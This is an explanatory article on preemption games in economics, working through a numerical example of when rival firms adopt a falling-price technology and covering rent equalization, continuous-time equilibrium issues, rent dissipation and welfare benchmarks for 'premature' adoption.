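# Preemption games: adopting a technology too early for fear of being beaten

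## When a single firm should adopt a technology

A preemption game is an economic model in which two or more players each decide when to take an irreversible step, and each gains from taking it before the others. Economists use such games mainly to study the adoption of new technology. Typically, a few firms compete, a machine or process gets cheaper every year, and a firm's profits are highest while its rivals do not yet have the machine. Waiting saves money but may let a rival adopt first. The literature goes back to Jennifer Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981) and Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985). The best-known result, from the later paper, is that with two firms the threat of being beaten can bring adoption forward until being first is worth no more than being second. Whether the same pressure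 acts on an AI developer that expects its lead to shrink is a more recent question.

Haste of this kind is surprising because firms are usually slow to adopt new technology. Heidrun Hoppe's survey *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (2002) gives the example of the basic oxygen furnace, a major advance in steelmaking that dates from 1949. No major American steel producer adopted it until 1964. The furnace accounted for only 12.2% of American steel capacity in 1968 but 80% by 1980, which Hoppe reads as a sign that adopting it was generally profitable. Hall and Khan's *Adoption of New Technology* (2003) observes more generally that an invention often looks like a single event, while its spread is continuous and rather slow.

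Hoppe's survey gives several explanations for the delay that don't involve rivalry. A firm may expect the price of the new equipment to fall. It may be so practiced with its old process that switching gains it little at first, or it may employ people whose skills are specific to that process. Some technologies are worth more once other firms use them, so each firm would like another to adopt first. A firm that is unsure whether the technology will be profitable also has a reason to wait and learn more. The theory of preemption starts with the falling price and assumes the other explanations don't apply.

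### A worked example

Suppose a new machine costs 200 today and its price falls continuously at a rate of 10% a year (about 9.5% over each full year), so that after t years it costs 200 × e^(−0.1t). A firm earns 10 a year from the machine if no other firm has it. If two firms have it, they compete and earn 4 a year each. A firm without it earns nothing. The interest rate is 10% a year. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

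The firm adopts the technology by buying the machine once, at a date it chooses, and cannot sell it back. Economists call such a purchase irreversible. The 10 and the 4 are flow profits, meaning profits per unit of time.

The firm discounts money to compare amounts at different dates. At an interest rate of 10%, a sum of 100 that arrives in ten years has a present value (its worth today) of 100 × e^(−1), or about 37, because 37 put in the bank now would grow to 100 by then. A profit of 10 a year forever has a present value of 100, since 100 in the bank earns 10 a year. Likewise, 4 a year forever is worth 40.

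The simplest case is a firm that knows that nobody else will ever buy the machine. If it adopts at date t, it acquires at that moment a stream worth 100 and pays 200 × e^(−0.1t) for it. Discounting both amounts back to today gives its payoff:

f(t) = 100 × e^(−0.1t) − 200 × e^(−0.2t)

The price term has the exponent 0.2 because it shrinks both as the machine gets cheaper and as the payment moves further into the future.

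The payoff is largest if the firm buys when the price falls to 50, in year 13.9. By waiting, the firm gives up profit at a rate of 10 a year, but it saves 20% of the current price per year. Half of that saving is interest on the money it has not yet spent, and the other half comes from the falling price. While the price is above 50, the saving exceeds 10 and the firm should wait. The price reaches 50 when e^(−0.1t) = 1/4, that is, at t = 10 × ln 4, or year 13.9. Setting the derivative of f(t) to zero gives the same date, since it yields 10 × e^(−0.1t) = 40 × e^(−0.2t), with the discounted profit forgone on the left and the discounted cost saved on the right.

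This is the firm's stand-alone date, the date it would choose if its place in the order of adoption were guaranteed. The term comes from Katz and Shapiro. In *Clustering in N-Player Preemption Games*, Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2014) derive the general version of the condition for any price path that falls at a decreasing rate. They also require that the machine initially cost more than even a permanent monopoly would be worth (here 200 against 100), so that nobody buys at once, and that it eventually become cheap enough for the last firm to want it. The example meets both requirements.

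That last firm has its own stand-alone date. A firm that adopts second earns 4 a year, so it gives up less by waiting, and it adopts when 20% of the price has fallen to 4. The price is then 20, and the date is 10 × ln 10, or year 23.0. The table shows the price over time and the present value, as of today, of adopting at each date.

| Year of adoption | Price of the machine | Saving from waiting, per year | Payoff if earning 10 a year forever | Payoff if earning 4 a year forever |
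|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 40 | −100 | −160 |
| 6.9 | 100 | 20 | 0 | −30 |
| 13.9 | 50 | 10 | **12.5** | −2.5 |
| 16.1 | 40 | 8 | 12 | 0 |
| 23.0 | 20 | 4 | 8 | **2** |

The second row is relevant to the steel furnace. From year 6.9 the machine is worth its price to a sole adopter, but the firm does best to wait another seven years, even though the textbook rule is to invest whenever the return exceeds the cost. The firm is getting a better deal by waiting, though an observer in year 12 who saw a profitable technology unused might suspect incompetence. The same reasoning applies if the machine improves instead of getting cheaper. Ulrich Doraszelski, whose work Hoppe surveys, argued that firms' wish to wait until a new technology is sufficiently advanced may explain why American steelmakers lagged.

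A faster fall in price can lead a firm to adopt earlier. If the price fell by 20% a year instead of 10%, a single firm would wait for a price of 33 instead of 50, but the price would reach that level sooner, and the firm would adopt around year 9.

The sole adopter's best date stays the same if a rival will adopt sufficiently later. Suppose the firm knows that a rival will arrive in year 23.0 and cut its profit from 10 to 4. Its total payoff falls, but its best date is still year 13.9, because a short delay around then still costs it profit at a rate of 10 a year. The best date depends on the profit the firm would be earning at that time, so year 13.9 is the natural reference point for a first adopter whose rival comes later.

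For a single firm, it makes no difference that the purchase is irreversible. A leasing company would have to charge 20% of the machine's current price per year to cover its interest and the fall in the machine's value, so a firm that could rent by the day would start on the same date as one that had to buy. Irreversibility begins to matter when there is a rival, because a firm that has already paid for its machine will keep using it whatever anyone else does, and a competitor thinking of buying has to take that into account.

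### Where the gain from being first comes from

In the example, the first adopter earns 10 a year until the second firm buys, and from then on the two earn the same. The incentive to adopt first arises because adoption adds more to the first firm's profit (from 0 to 10) than to the second's (from 0 to 4). Reinganum's model, as Hoppe sets it out, makes the same assumption, but both firms are already earning profits, and when one adopts, the other's profits fall because the adopter takes some of its customers. The running example leaves out this loss, as Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler do, so it fits a new market better than a cheaper way of serving an old one.

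An early mover may also keep an advantage after others have followed. Research on business strategy has studied this mostly for firms entering new markets. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) traced the advantage to technological leadership, early capture of scarce assets, and the costs buyers face in switching to a later brand. *First Mover Advantage* (Lieberman, 2010), an encyclopedia entry, added network effects, which arise when customers want the product that other customers already use. Lieberman writes there that capturing scarce resources seldom brings a large advantage in practice, and that technological leadership is hard to hold where progress is rapid, because rivals have more chances to overtake the pioneer. Followers also benefit from the pioneer's spending on research and on teaching customers what the product is for. In *How First-Mover Advantage, Once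 Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* (UCLA Anderson Review, 2026), Lieberman is quoted as saying that "on balance, first-movers don't do well." Preemption models assume a first-mover advantage, so how far they apply to an industry depends on whether it has one.

### Adoption games and patent races

The word "preemption" has a rather different meaning in the theory of patent races, where firms spend money on research in the hope of inventing a technology first. In an adoption game, the technology already exists and anyone can buy it at the going price, so firms decide only when to adopt it. Reinganum (1989), in *The timing of innovation*, treats the spread of an already perfected innovation separately from the race to produce it.

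The loser of a patent race may also have nothing to show for its research, whereas a firm that adopts second still gets its machine and, in the running example, makes a small profit. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, model two firms that pay a fixed cost per unit of time while they do research. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment rises with the time it has already spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to justify research by one firm but not by both, and one firm starts slightly earlier. If both kept going, the early starter would be the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable even against a competitor. It would then certainly stay, and the other firm, facing a loss, would have to give up. The late starter can foresee this, so if it has no way of overtaking, it drops out at the beginning,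 even when the other firm's head start is tiny.

In this race, a firm preempts its rival by driving it out, which reduces competition. In an adoption game, the second firm stays in the market and adopts later, and the threat each firm poses to the other affects when the first one adopts. Results about one kind of game do not apply to the other without further argument, and real industries often mix the two because firms both invent technology and decide when to use it.

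### Equilibrium and empty threats

When each firm's best date depends on the other's, economists predict what the two firms will do by looking for an equilibrium. The basic concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per player, in which no player could do better by changing only its own plan. In his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, which went to John Nash, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, Karl-Göran Mäler stressed that such an outcome can be bad for everyone even though each player acts sensibly, and gave trade wars as an example. In the running example, suppose that firm A plans to buy in year 13.9 whatever happens and firm B plans to buy in year 23.0. A is already at its best date. If B bought just before A, A would still buy in year 13.9, and B would have paid about 50 for a stream worth little more than 40. Neither firm gains by changing its plan, so the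 two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

However, A's plan deters B only because it commits A to buying in year 13.9 even if B has bought the day before. If B did so, A would face a price of 50 for a machine that would now earn it 4 a year, a stream worth 40, and would do better to wait until year 23.0. B therefore has no reason to believe A's threat unless A has somehow bound itself in advance. Selten's refinement, the subgame-perfect equilibrium, excludes such threats by requiring each player's plan to be its best course from every point the game could reach, including points that the plans themselves would never lead to. Without this requirement, almost any threat can deter a rival. In the patent race of Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm that was behind could drive out the leader merely by vowing to continue no matter what. Fudenberg and Tirole applied the requirement to the adoption of new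 technology, and it rules out A's plan to wait for year 13.9.

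## How a rival who can move first brings adoption forward

The first adoption still happens in year 13.9 if both firms have to fix their dates in advance. If each firm can instead watch the other and react, neither will wait that long, because its rival could adopt first.

### Firms that commit to a date

In Reinganum's model, two firms are making the same product with the same technology when someone announces a cheaper method. Each firm chooses an adoption date at the outset and cannot change it. Economists call this an open-loop game, though "fixed-date game" is a plainer name. Hoppe notes that fixed dates are equivalent to infinitely long information lags, because a firm that never learns what its rival has done cannot react to it. Two firms that placed binding orders years ahead, without knowing about each other's orders, would be in roughly this position.

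Reinganum assumes that a firm's flow profit is highest when it alone has adopted, lower when both firms have, lower still when neither has, and lowest, though still positive, when only its rival has. Reinganum also assumes, as in the running example, that adoption adds more to the first adopter's profit than to the second's.

A simple market has all these properties. Suppose a good sells for 10 minus the number of units on the market, and a unit costs 4 to make with the old process and 1 with the new one. Each of two firms picks its most profitable output given the other's output. With the old process, each earns 4. If one firm adopts, it earns 16 and its rival earns 1. If both adopt, each earns 9. Economists call the rival's drop from 4 to 1 business stealing, since the firm with lower costs sells more and pushes the price down for the other. The first adopter gains 12, and the second gains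 8 by following. Hoppe reports that the assumptions hold in general for firms that choose quantities and face straight-line demand.

The declining gain separates the two adoption dates in the running example, years 13.9 and 23.0. The second firm's payoff has a present value of 2. The first firm would get 12.5 if the second firm never adopted, but from year 23.0 competition costs it 6 a year. That loss is worth 60 in year 23.0 and 6 today, so the first firm's payoff is 6.5.

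Two identical firms thus end up with 6.5 and 2. There is also an equilibrium with the roles reversed, so the model does not determine which firm gets which.

Reinganum (1981), in *Market structure and the diffusion of new technology*, extended the result to many firms and showed that they adopt in sequence if adopting is worth less the more firms have already done so. She attributed the sequence purely to strategic behavior, since the firms are identical and know exactly what the innovation is worth. Quirmbach (1986), in *The Diffusion of New Technology and the Market for an Innovation*, found instead that the sequence comes from the pattern of falling benefits and falling adoption costs, and that strategic behavior is not essential. The running example supports Quirmbach. Adoption in year 13.9 follows from a gain of 10 and a falling price, and adoption in year 23.0 follows from a gain of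 4 and the same falling price. A firm can calculate either date without guessing how its rival would respond.

### Firms that can watch each other

Fudenberg and Tirole dropped the assumption that firms can commit. In their version, each firm sees at every moment whether the other has adopted and can respond at once. Economists call this a closed-loop game, but we will call it the observed-rival game.

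Firm A's plan to buy in year 13.9 whatever happens is then an empty threat. If firm B buys the day before, A will wait until year 23.0, so B has the market to itself for nine years and gets almost 6.5 instead of 2.

The first step in working out what the firms will do is to fix the response of whichever firm comes second. Once its rival has adopted, the remaining firm gains 4 a year from the machine, whenever the rival bought. It therefore buys in year 23.0, or at once if the rival adopted later than that. With this response settled, the payoffs depend only on the date of the first adoption. Write x for e^(−0.1t), the present value of 1 received in year t. The firm that adopts first, the leader, gets

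100x − 200x² − 6

where the 6 is the loss from the rival's arrival in year 23.0. The follower gets 2 whatever the leader's date. The table shows both payoffs, along with what each firm would get if the two bought at the same moment, which becomes important later in the section.

| Year of first adoption | Price of the machine | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff | Payoff to each if both buy at once |
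|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | 121 | −18.9 | 2 | −49.3 |
| 8.0 | 90 | −1.4 | 2 | −22.4 |
| 9.2 | 80 | **2** | **2** | −16 |
| 11.0 | 67 | 5.1 | 2 | −8.8 |
| 13.9 | 50 | 6.5 | 2 | −2.5 |
| 16.1 | 40 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 20.0 | 27 | 3.9 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 23.0 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The argument starts at year 13.9 and works back toward the present. A cannot count on leading in year 13.9, because B would rather buy slightly sooner. But B cannot count on that date either, since A would rather buy slightly sooner still. Year 13 is no safer, because leading is worth 6.4 then and following is worth 2. In year 11, leading is still worth 5.1, so a firm that expected its rival to buy then would get in first. The incentive to undercut disappears only when leading is worth no more than following. Setting 100x − 200x² − 6 equal to 2 gives x = 0.4, which is year 9.2. (The other solution, x = 0.1, is year 23.0, when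 the leader and the follower would be buying together.)

Checking every other date also shows that the first adoption must happen in year 9.2. If it were certain to happen between year 9.2 and year 23.0, the second firm would get 2 and could have had more by buying a little before its rival. If it happened before year 9.2, the leader would get less than 2 and could have had 2 by letting the other firm lead. If both firms meant to wait until year 23.0 or later, either could instead buy in year 13.9 and get 6.5.

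So one firm adopts in year 9.2 and the other in year 23.0. In Hoppe's account of the theorem, identical firms each have an even chance of being the leader. The rival's threat brings the first adoption forward by 4.7 years, and the leader pays 80 for a machine it would have bought for 50 if its place as leader had been guaranteed.

Fudenberg and Tirole called the result rent equalization. A rent is profit beyond what a firm needs to be willing to take part, and in this equilibrium the leader's rent and the follower's are both 2, though their yearly profits differ. In year 15, the leader earns 10 and the follower earns nothing, but the leader paid 80 for its position. Measured in the money of year 9.2, it bought a monopoly lasting until year 23.0, worth 75, and half the market after that, worth 10, for a gain of 5. The follower spends 20 in year 23.0 on a stream of profits worth 40, and its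 gain of 20 is also worth 5 in year 9.2.

Leading in year 9.2 instead of year 13.9 brings extra monopoly profit with a present value of 15 but raises the present value of the cost by 19.5. The leader therefore loses 4.5, which equals the value of being first when the dates were fixed (6.5 minus 2). The next section covers whether this loss to the leader is also a loss to society.

### Why the follower waits, and why the leader does not

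Competition brings the leader's adoption forward by almost five years but doesn't change the follower's date. After the leader adopts in year 9.2, the follower has no one left to beat, so it waits until year 23.0, which is still the best date for a firm that will earn 4 a year from the machine.

The leader can rely on this delay because it cannot return its machine. Steg (2016), in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, attributes the deterrent in Fudenberg and Tirole's argument to irreversibility and subgame perfection together. A second buyer must expect to share the market, so it will not buy until the machine is cheap. If firms could rent the machine by the day, none would have a reason to start as early as year 9.2, because it would pay 16 a year to earn 10 and its rival could still rent one the next morning.

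In year 9.2, the leader would like the price to fall further, and its payoff would indeed be rising if it could safely wait. It buys because its rival is ready to buy the moment it hesitates, and the rival's readiness is credible, since leading is worth more than 2 at any date shortly after year 9.2. Each firm can then compare its alternatives:

- A firm that leads before year 9.2 gets less than 2. In year 8, it would lose 1.4.
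- The leader that lets year 9.2 pass becomes the follower and gets 2, so it gains nothing by delay.
- The follower that buys alongside the leader in year 9.2 loses 16.
- The follower that buys at any other later date gets less than it would in year 23.0.

Leading and following are equally profitable, so a firm that adopts second has no reason to regret it, unlike the loser in most contests.

### How far the date moves

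The size of the shift depends on how much competition would reduce profits. If each firm earns d a year instead of 4 once both have adopted, and nothing else changes, solving the same equation gives a purchase price for the leader of 100 − 5d. With d = 4, that price is 80. With d = 8, the firms barely reduce each other's profits, and the leader waits until year 12.0, when the price is 60. As d rises toward 10, competition has less effect and the leader's date approaches the stand-alone date, year 13.9. As d falls toward zero, the market becomes nearly winner-take-all and the price at first adoption approaches 100, which the machine reaches in year 6.9. At that price, even a permanent monopolist would only break even.

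Business stealing, which the running example leaves out, also brings adoption forward. Suppose each firm earns 2 a year from an older product until its rival gets the machine, after which the old product earns nothing. A sole adopter earns 12 a year in all, and each of two adopters earns 4. This keeps the gains from adoption at 10 and 4, so the stand-alone dates don't change. But a firm that is beaten now also loses its old income from the day its rival adopts, so being beaten early is worse than being beaten late. The leader's and follower's payoffs become equal at x = 0.5, or year 6.9, when the price is 100. Each firm's payoff is then 12. With fixed dates, the first adopter would have had 24.5 and the second 17, so in this market preemption leaves the second adopter worse off too.

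The threat of a rival moving first brings adoption forward even when the interest rate is low. In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg plots the model with an interest rate of 2% and a machine whose price falls by 8% a period. He keeps the 10-to-4 ratio between a sole adopter's profit and the profit each firm earns when both have adopted. With these figures, a firm whose lead was guaranteed would adopt at about date 15. The leader's and follower's payoffs are equal at about date 7, and the follower adopts at about date 26.5.

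The result in the running example no longer holds if even one firm can commit. Suppose that A can bind itself at the start to buy in year 13.9, but B cannot commit. If B buys earlier, A will still buy in year 13.9, and B will lose at least 2.5 as leader. B therefore follows in year 23.0, and the payoffs are again 6.5 for A and 2 for B. A benefits from being unable to react, provided that B knows it. *To Commit or Not to Commit in Product-Innovation Timing Games* (Sun, 2025) studies this case, along with those in which both firms or neither can commit, for a new product whose quality improves with time.

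Fudenberg and Tirole also identified two limits to their result. If the gain from preemption is small enough, there is another equilibrium in which both firms adopt late, and with more than two firms the rents need not be equal. Neither exception arises in the running example, where the most that two firms can get by adopting together is 2.

### The missing next moment

The argument so far has used phrases such as "slightly sooner" and "the moment it hesitates." These are hard to make exact when time is continuous, because there is no last moment before year 13.9 or first moment after year 9.2. In *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty*, Steg explains that a model therefore cannot simply let firms choose between "invest" and "wait" at every instant, as players do in a game with turns, because their choices may not determine an outcome. One remedy is to impose a delay on reactions. Timing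 games usually instead have each firm plan a date at which it will invest if nobody has invested before. The firm with the earlier date invests first, and the other then reconsiders.

Plans of this kind still cannot support the equilibrium in year 9.2. If B plans to buy in year 9.3, A can wait until just before then and get more than 2. If both plan to buy at exactly year 9.2, each pays 80 and loses 16. B has to be ready to buy immediately after year 9.2, but there is no first date after year 9.2 for B to choose.

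B might try to deter A from waiting by choosing its own date at random. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, proves that this fails too. The value of leading rises at a rate of 2.4 a year around year 9.2, so A will wait unless there is a sufficient chance that B buys in the meantime and leaves A with the follower's 2. But just after year 9.2, leading is worth hardly more than following, so A loses little by being beaten. To make waiting unattractive, B would have to buy at a rate of about 365 a year one day after year 9.2 and about 12 a year one month after, or roughly one divided by the time elapsed. Over even the shortest interval that begins in year 9.2, these rates add up to infinity, which means that B would already have bought in year 9.2 with certainty. A firm that knew its rival would buy then would not buy at the same time, because it would lose 16.

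Fudenberg and Tirole's solution was to let a firm choose a probability of adopting at each instant, as well as a date. The outcome at any instant is then defined as if the two firms played round after round, each adopting with its chosen probability in every round, until at least one adopted. No time passes between rounds.

The equilibrium probability follows from indifference. Let p be the chance that B adopts in a given round. If A adopts, it gets the leader's payoff with probability 1 − p and the payoff from buying together with probability p. If A holds back, it can expect the follower's payoff of 2. A is willing to randomize only if the two are equal, which requires

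p = (leader's payoff − follower's payoff) ÷ (leader's payoff − payoff if both buy at once)

In the running example, p = (10/3)(0.4 − x), which is 0 in year 9.2, 0.5 in year 13.9 and 1 in year 23.0.

If the game reached year 13.9 with no machine sold, each firm would adopt with probability 0.5 in every round. It would then be equally likely that A alone bought, that B alone bought, or that both bought by mistake. A firm would get 6.5 from buying alone, 2 from being the follower and −2.5 from a joint purchase, for an average of 2. The risk of buying together therefore keeps each firm's payoff down to the follower's level, even at dates when leading alone would be very profitable. At dates closer to year 9.2, the probability of adopting in each round is lower, and it approaches zero. One firm still adopts eventually, because the rounds never run out, but the chance that both adopt in the same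 round vanishes. So at year 9.2 exactly one firm buys, with A and B equally likely to be the buyer.

The endless rounds were meant to represent firms deciding at separate dates very close together. Steg points out that Fudenberg and Tirole illustrated this link only with a simpler game, in which two players may each grab a dollar. He thinks the link needs proof because games with separate dates can depend heavily on what happens in the last period. He proves that for any set of separate dates, there is exactly one subgame-perfect equilibrium in which the two firms behave alike, and that as the gaps between dates shrink to nothing, its outcome approaches the one Fudenberg and Tirole described.

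His formula for separate dates shows how this works in the running example. If the firms decide once a year, neither buys in year 9, when leading is still worth less than 2. Each buys with probability 0.11 in year 10, 0.22 in year 11, and 0.33 in year 12. There is about an even chance that at least one firm has bought by year 11, and about a 17% chance that both buy in the same year. With monthly decisions, the first adoption typically comes seven or eight months after year 9.2, and the chance that both firms buy in the same month is about 5%. With daily decisions, the first adoption comes within a couple of months of year 9.2, and the chance that both buy on the same day is about 1%. Each firm's expected payoff is 2 in every case, so the equality of payoffs does not depend on the idealization of continuous time, although the exact adoption date and the certainty that the firms won't buy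 at the same time do.

Steg also finds equilibria with separate decision dates in which the firms take turns. With yearly decisions, for example, A might be sure to buy in year 10 if nobody has, B in year 11, A in year 12, and so on. A then leads in year 10 and gets 3.7, because B knows that buying in the same year would be ruinous. A's advantage comes from the gap between dates and would be less than 0.01 with daily decisions. The firms never reach the later turns, but what they would do there depends on how the dates are spaced and whose turn comes first, so behavior at those dates need not converge as the gaps shrink.

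In a comment on Fudenberg and Tirole's paper, Min-Hung Tsay (2012) showed that their stated assumptions do not guarantee that the preemption equilibrium exists. This does not affect the running example, because its payoffs can be checked date by date. Riedel and Steg (2014), in *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria in Stochastic Timing Games*, studied games in which profits change randomly over time. They argue that no good general notion of subgame perfection exists for continuous time, propose one for timing games, and use it to justify equilibria that economists had been using without a sound foundation. Like Fudenberg and Tirole, they need mixed strategies, in which firms randomize, because many preemption games have no other equilibrium.

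Many economists now avoid Fudenberg and Tirole's strategies by assuming a coin toss. If both firms try to buy at the same instant, the toss lets one of them in, and the other is free to reconsider. Both firms can then plan to buy in year 9.2, since the winner and loser each get 2 and neither can do better by planning another date. The coin toss assumes away the possibility that both firms adopt by mistake, but this doesn't change the result in a game that starts before year 9.2, because no such mistake would occur under Fudenberg and Tirole's strategies either. The results differ if the game starts later. In year 13.9, the coin toss would give each firm an average of 4.25, halfway between 6.5 and 2, whereas under Fudenberg and Tirole's strategies the risk that both adopt lowers the average to 2.

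## Wasted profit, and what "premature" is measured against

In the running example, the threat of being beaten makes the leader buy while the machine is still expensive, which costs it 4.5. Economists call such a loss rent dissipation, because firms that compete for a rent use up some or all of it trying to win it.

Dissipation is the profit the firms lose in reaching equal payoffs. It is separate from rent equalization, because the equal payoffs can be large, small or zero.

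The loss is measured against the most that the two firms could earn together. If they acted as one company, they would buy a single machine in year 13.9 and make 12.5. They would not buy a second, because competition between two machines would cut their combined profit from 10 a year to 8. When the firms commit to dates, they make 8.5, which is 4 less, because the follower's purchase brings the follower 2 and costs the leader 6. When the firms can watch each other, they make only 4, and the further loss of 4.5 comes entirely from the leader buying early.

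The table repeats the calculation for weaker and stronger competition, changing only the profit each firm earns once both have adopted.

| Yearly profit of each firm once both have adopted | Most the two firms could earn together | Total with committed dates | Total with preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 17 | 16.5 | 16 |

In the top row, a second machine would earn nothing, so the follower never buys one and its payoff is zero. The threat of preemption pushes the leader's payoff to zero as well, so the rent is fully dissipated, and the leader buys in year 6.9 at a price of 100. In the bottom row, the firms hardly reduce each other's profits, and preemption costs them only 0.5. The leader and follower have equal payoffs in each of the three rows, but the rent disappears completely only when coming second is worth nothing.

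Preemption can also leave firms worse off than if the technology had never existed. In the variant where each firm earns 2 a year from an older product until its rival gets the machine, each firm's payoff under preemption is 12. Without the machine, each would have kept its 2 a year forever, which is worth 20. Hoppe calls it "excessive rent dissipation" when both firms would do better if one could credibly promise not to preempt the other. That is true in this variant, where the firms would get 24.5 and 17 if the order were settled. In the main example, only the leader would gain from such a promise, because the follower gets 2 either way.

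### From lobbying to adoption dates

The idea that rivals compete away a rent comes from the study of lobbying. Suppose a government will give one firm an import license worth 100, and several firms hire lobbyists to get it. If they spend 100 in total, the firms as a group gain nothing from the license. *Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) traces the standard model of such contests to Gordon Tullock's work of 1967 and 1974, and its motivation to papers on rent-seeking by Anne Krueger (1974) and Richard Posner (1975).

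Rivals do not always spend the full value of the prize between them. In the standard model, each player's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. With two players and a prize of 100, each spends 25, so half of the prize survives. Neither gains by spending more, because raising its spending to 30 would cost an extra 5 and add only 4.5 to its expected winnings, which would rise from 50 to 54.5. With n players who spend at the same time, the total is (n − 1)/n of the prize, so ten players spend 90 in total.

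Hinnosaar points out that nearly full dissipation would therefore need an unrealistically large number of players, but shows that far fewer are needed if they spend in turn and can see what earlier players have spent. Early players then spend more to discourage later ones. Five players moving in turn spend more in total than 24 moving at once, and 14 moving in turn spend more than 16,000 moving at once. Being able to see rivals' moves also increases waste in an adoption game, but the parallel is loose. Two firms are enough for this to happen in the adoption game, whereas two players in the standard lobbying contest spend the same total whether they move in turn or at once.

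Fudenberg and Tirole (1987), in *Understanding Rent Dissipation*, examined when full dissipation follows from a game with explicit moves rather than being assumed. Results on investment timing are mixed. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler describe a 1984 model by Gilbert and Harris in which firms add production capacity in large lumps. The firms make positive profits if they cannot observe each other's investments, but if they can, there are equilibria in which the rents are completely dissipated.

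Mills (1988), in *Preemptive Investment Timing*, found that the outcome depends on whether making a credible threat costs anything. In the running example it costs nothing, because a firm ready to buy in year 9.3 spends no money unless it buys. Suppose instead that a buyer first had to put up a building and could install the machine only later. To make its threat credible, a firm would have to pay for the building, and it might then lose the race anyway. Mills shows that when investment proceeds in steps like this, the investor's timing and profit are nearly the same as if it had no rivals.

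The results also vary when firms invest repeatedly. *Preemptive Adoptions of an Emerging Technology* (Riordan and Salant, 1994) lets two firms upgrade repeatedly as a technology improves. If the firms compete on price, one of them makes every adoption and the present value of profits is zero, but neither result need hold if they choose quantities. *Preemption and Rent Dissipation with Multiple Investments* also assumes price competition, but in a market that grows unpredictably. It finds no dissipation over a broad range of realistic conditions, and concludes that this casts doubt on models in which each firm invests only once. Each firm invests only once in the running example, so its loss of 4.5 illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate of what rivalry costs firms in general.

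### Three meanings of "premature"

An adoption is premature only relative to some benchmark. The simplest benchmark is the firm's own preferred date. By that standard, the leader in the running example adopts 4.7 years early and the follower adopts on time.

Judging by the date that is best for the firms together can change which adoptions count as premature. The two firms in the running example would jointly prefer that the second machine never be bought, so by this standard the follower is premature even though it adopts on its own preferred date. The leader's preferred date can be premature too. In the variant with the older product, the first adoption raises the adopter's profit by 10 a year but ends the 2 a year that its rival was earning. The firms together gain 8 a year, so they would want to wait until the price falls to 40, in year 16.1. A firm with no fear of being beaten would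 buy in year 13.9, more than two years earlier.

For society, the best date also depends on how the adoption affects everyone else, including customers. Suppose that the first adoption in the running example is worth an extra 6 a year to customers, because they can buy a product that they value at more than its price. The adoption then creates 16 a year in all, 10 for the firm and 6 for its customers. Waiting saves 20% of the machine's price per year, so society should wait until 20% of the price has fallen to 16. This happens in year 9.2, when the price is 80, and it is the same date at which preemption leads the firm to buy.

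In this case, preemption costs the leader 4.5 in profit but gives its customers 4.7 more years with the product, which are worth 9 to them today. Society therefore gains 4.5 compared with a purchase in year 13.9. A lone firm would wait too long because it ignores what its customers gain, and the threat from a rival happens to correct this. A loss of profit is therefore not enough to show that society is worse off.

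The match is exact only because the customers' gain is 6 a year. If they gain 2 a year, the adoption creates 12 a year in total, and the best date for society is year 12.0, so preemption brings the machine into use almost three years too early. If they gain 10 a year, the best date is year 6.9, and even preemption brings it into use too late. A gain near 6 is plausible. When demand follows a straight line and each unit costs the same to make, a monopolist's customers gain half as much as the monopolist earns, which would be 5 here. The purchase in year 9.2 would then be about eight months early.

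Some of the lost profit may also go to the machine's seller. If the price of 80 in year 9.2 reflects the labor and materials needed to build the machine, buying early uses up real resources. If the price is high because the seller has little competition, part of the 80 is the seller's profit, so part of the leader's loss is a transfer. Lobbying involves a similar distinction between bribes, which transfer money, and lobbyists' time, which is used up.

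The customers' gain can be calculated rather than invented. In the market that illustrated Reinganum's assumptions, the new process cuts the cost of a unit from 4 to 1. Customers' gain (what they are willing to pay, minus what they do pay) is 8 a year if neither firm has adopted, 12.5 if one has, and 18 if both have. If the new process requires a machine with the same falling price as before, each benchmark gives its own pair of adoption dates.

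| | First adoption | Second adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own preferred date | Year 12.0 | Year 16.1 |
| Best for the two firms together | Year 14.9 | Year 36.9 |
| Best for firms and customers together | Year 10.9 | Year 18.2 |
| What happens under preemption | Year 6.0 | Year 16.1 |

Under preemption, the first adoption comes too early by every standard. Society would be better off if the firm adopted in year 12.0, the date it would choose for itself, though that is slightly late for society. The second adoption comes two years too early for society and more than twenty years too early for the two firms combined. The second firm gains 8 a year by adopting, but part of that is profit taken from the leader, and firms and customers together gain only 6.5.

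Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, show the same bias in a setting without adoption dates. When a new firm causes existing firms to produce less, its entry is worth more to the entrant than to society. Argenziano and Schmidt-Dengler (2013), in *Competition, timing of entry and welfare in a preemption game*, extend this to timing. They show that when firms compete by choosing quantities after entering a market, every entry after the first comes earlier than is best for society. They also find that having more than two competitors does not bring the first entry forward. Extra rivals make later firms enter sooner, which shortens the first firm's time alone in the market and so gives it less reason to rush.

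### When others bear a cost

Adoption may also harm people who are neither buyers nor sellers. If the machine pollutes a river and causes damage of 4 a year, this offsets some of the customers' gain. The best date depends on the net gain to outsiders, which is the customers' gain minus the damage.

| Net yearly gain to outsiders from the first adoption | Best date for society | Adoption in year 9.2 is |
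|---|---|---|
| 10 | Year 6.9 | 2.2 years late |
| 6 | Year 9.2 | on time |
| 2 | Year 12.0 | 2.9 years early |
| 0 | Year 13.9 | 4.7 years early |
| −4 | Year 19.0 | 9.8 years early |
| −10 or less | Never | wrong at any date |

When the net gain is below zero, even a firm without rivals would adopt too early. At a net gain of −4, it would adopt five years too early, so removing the threat of preemption would correct only about half of the error.

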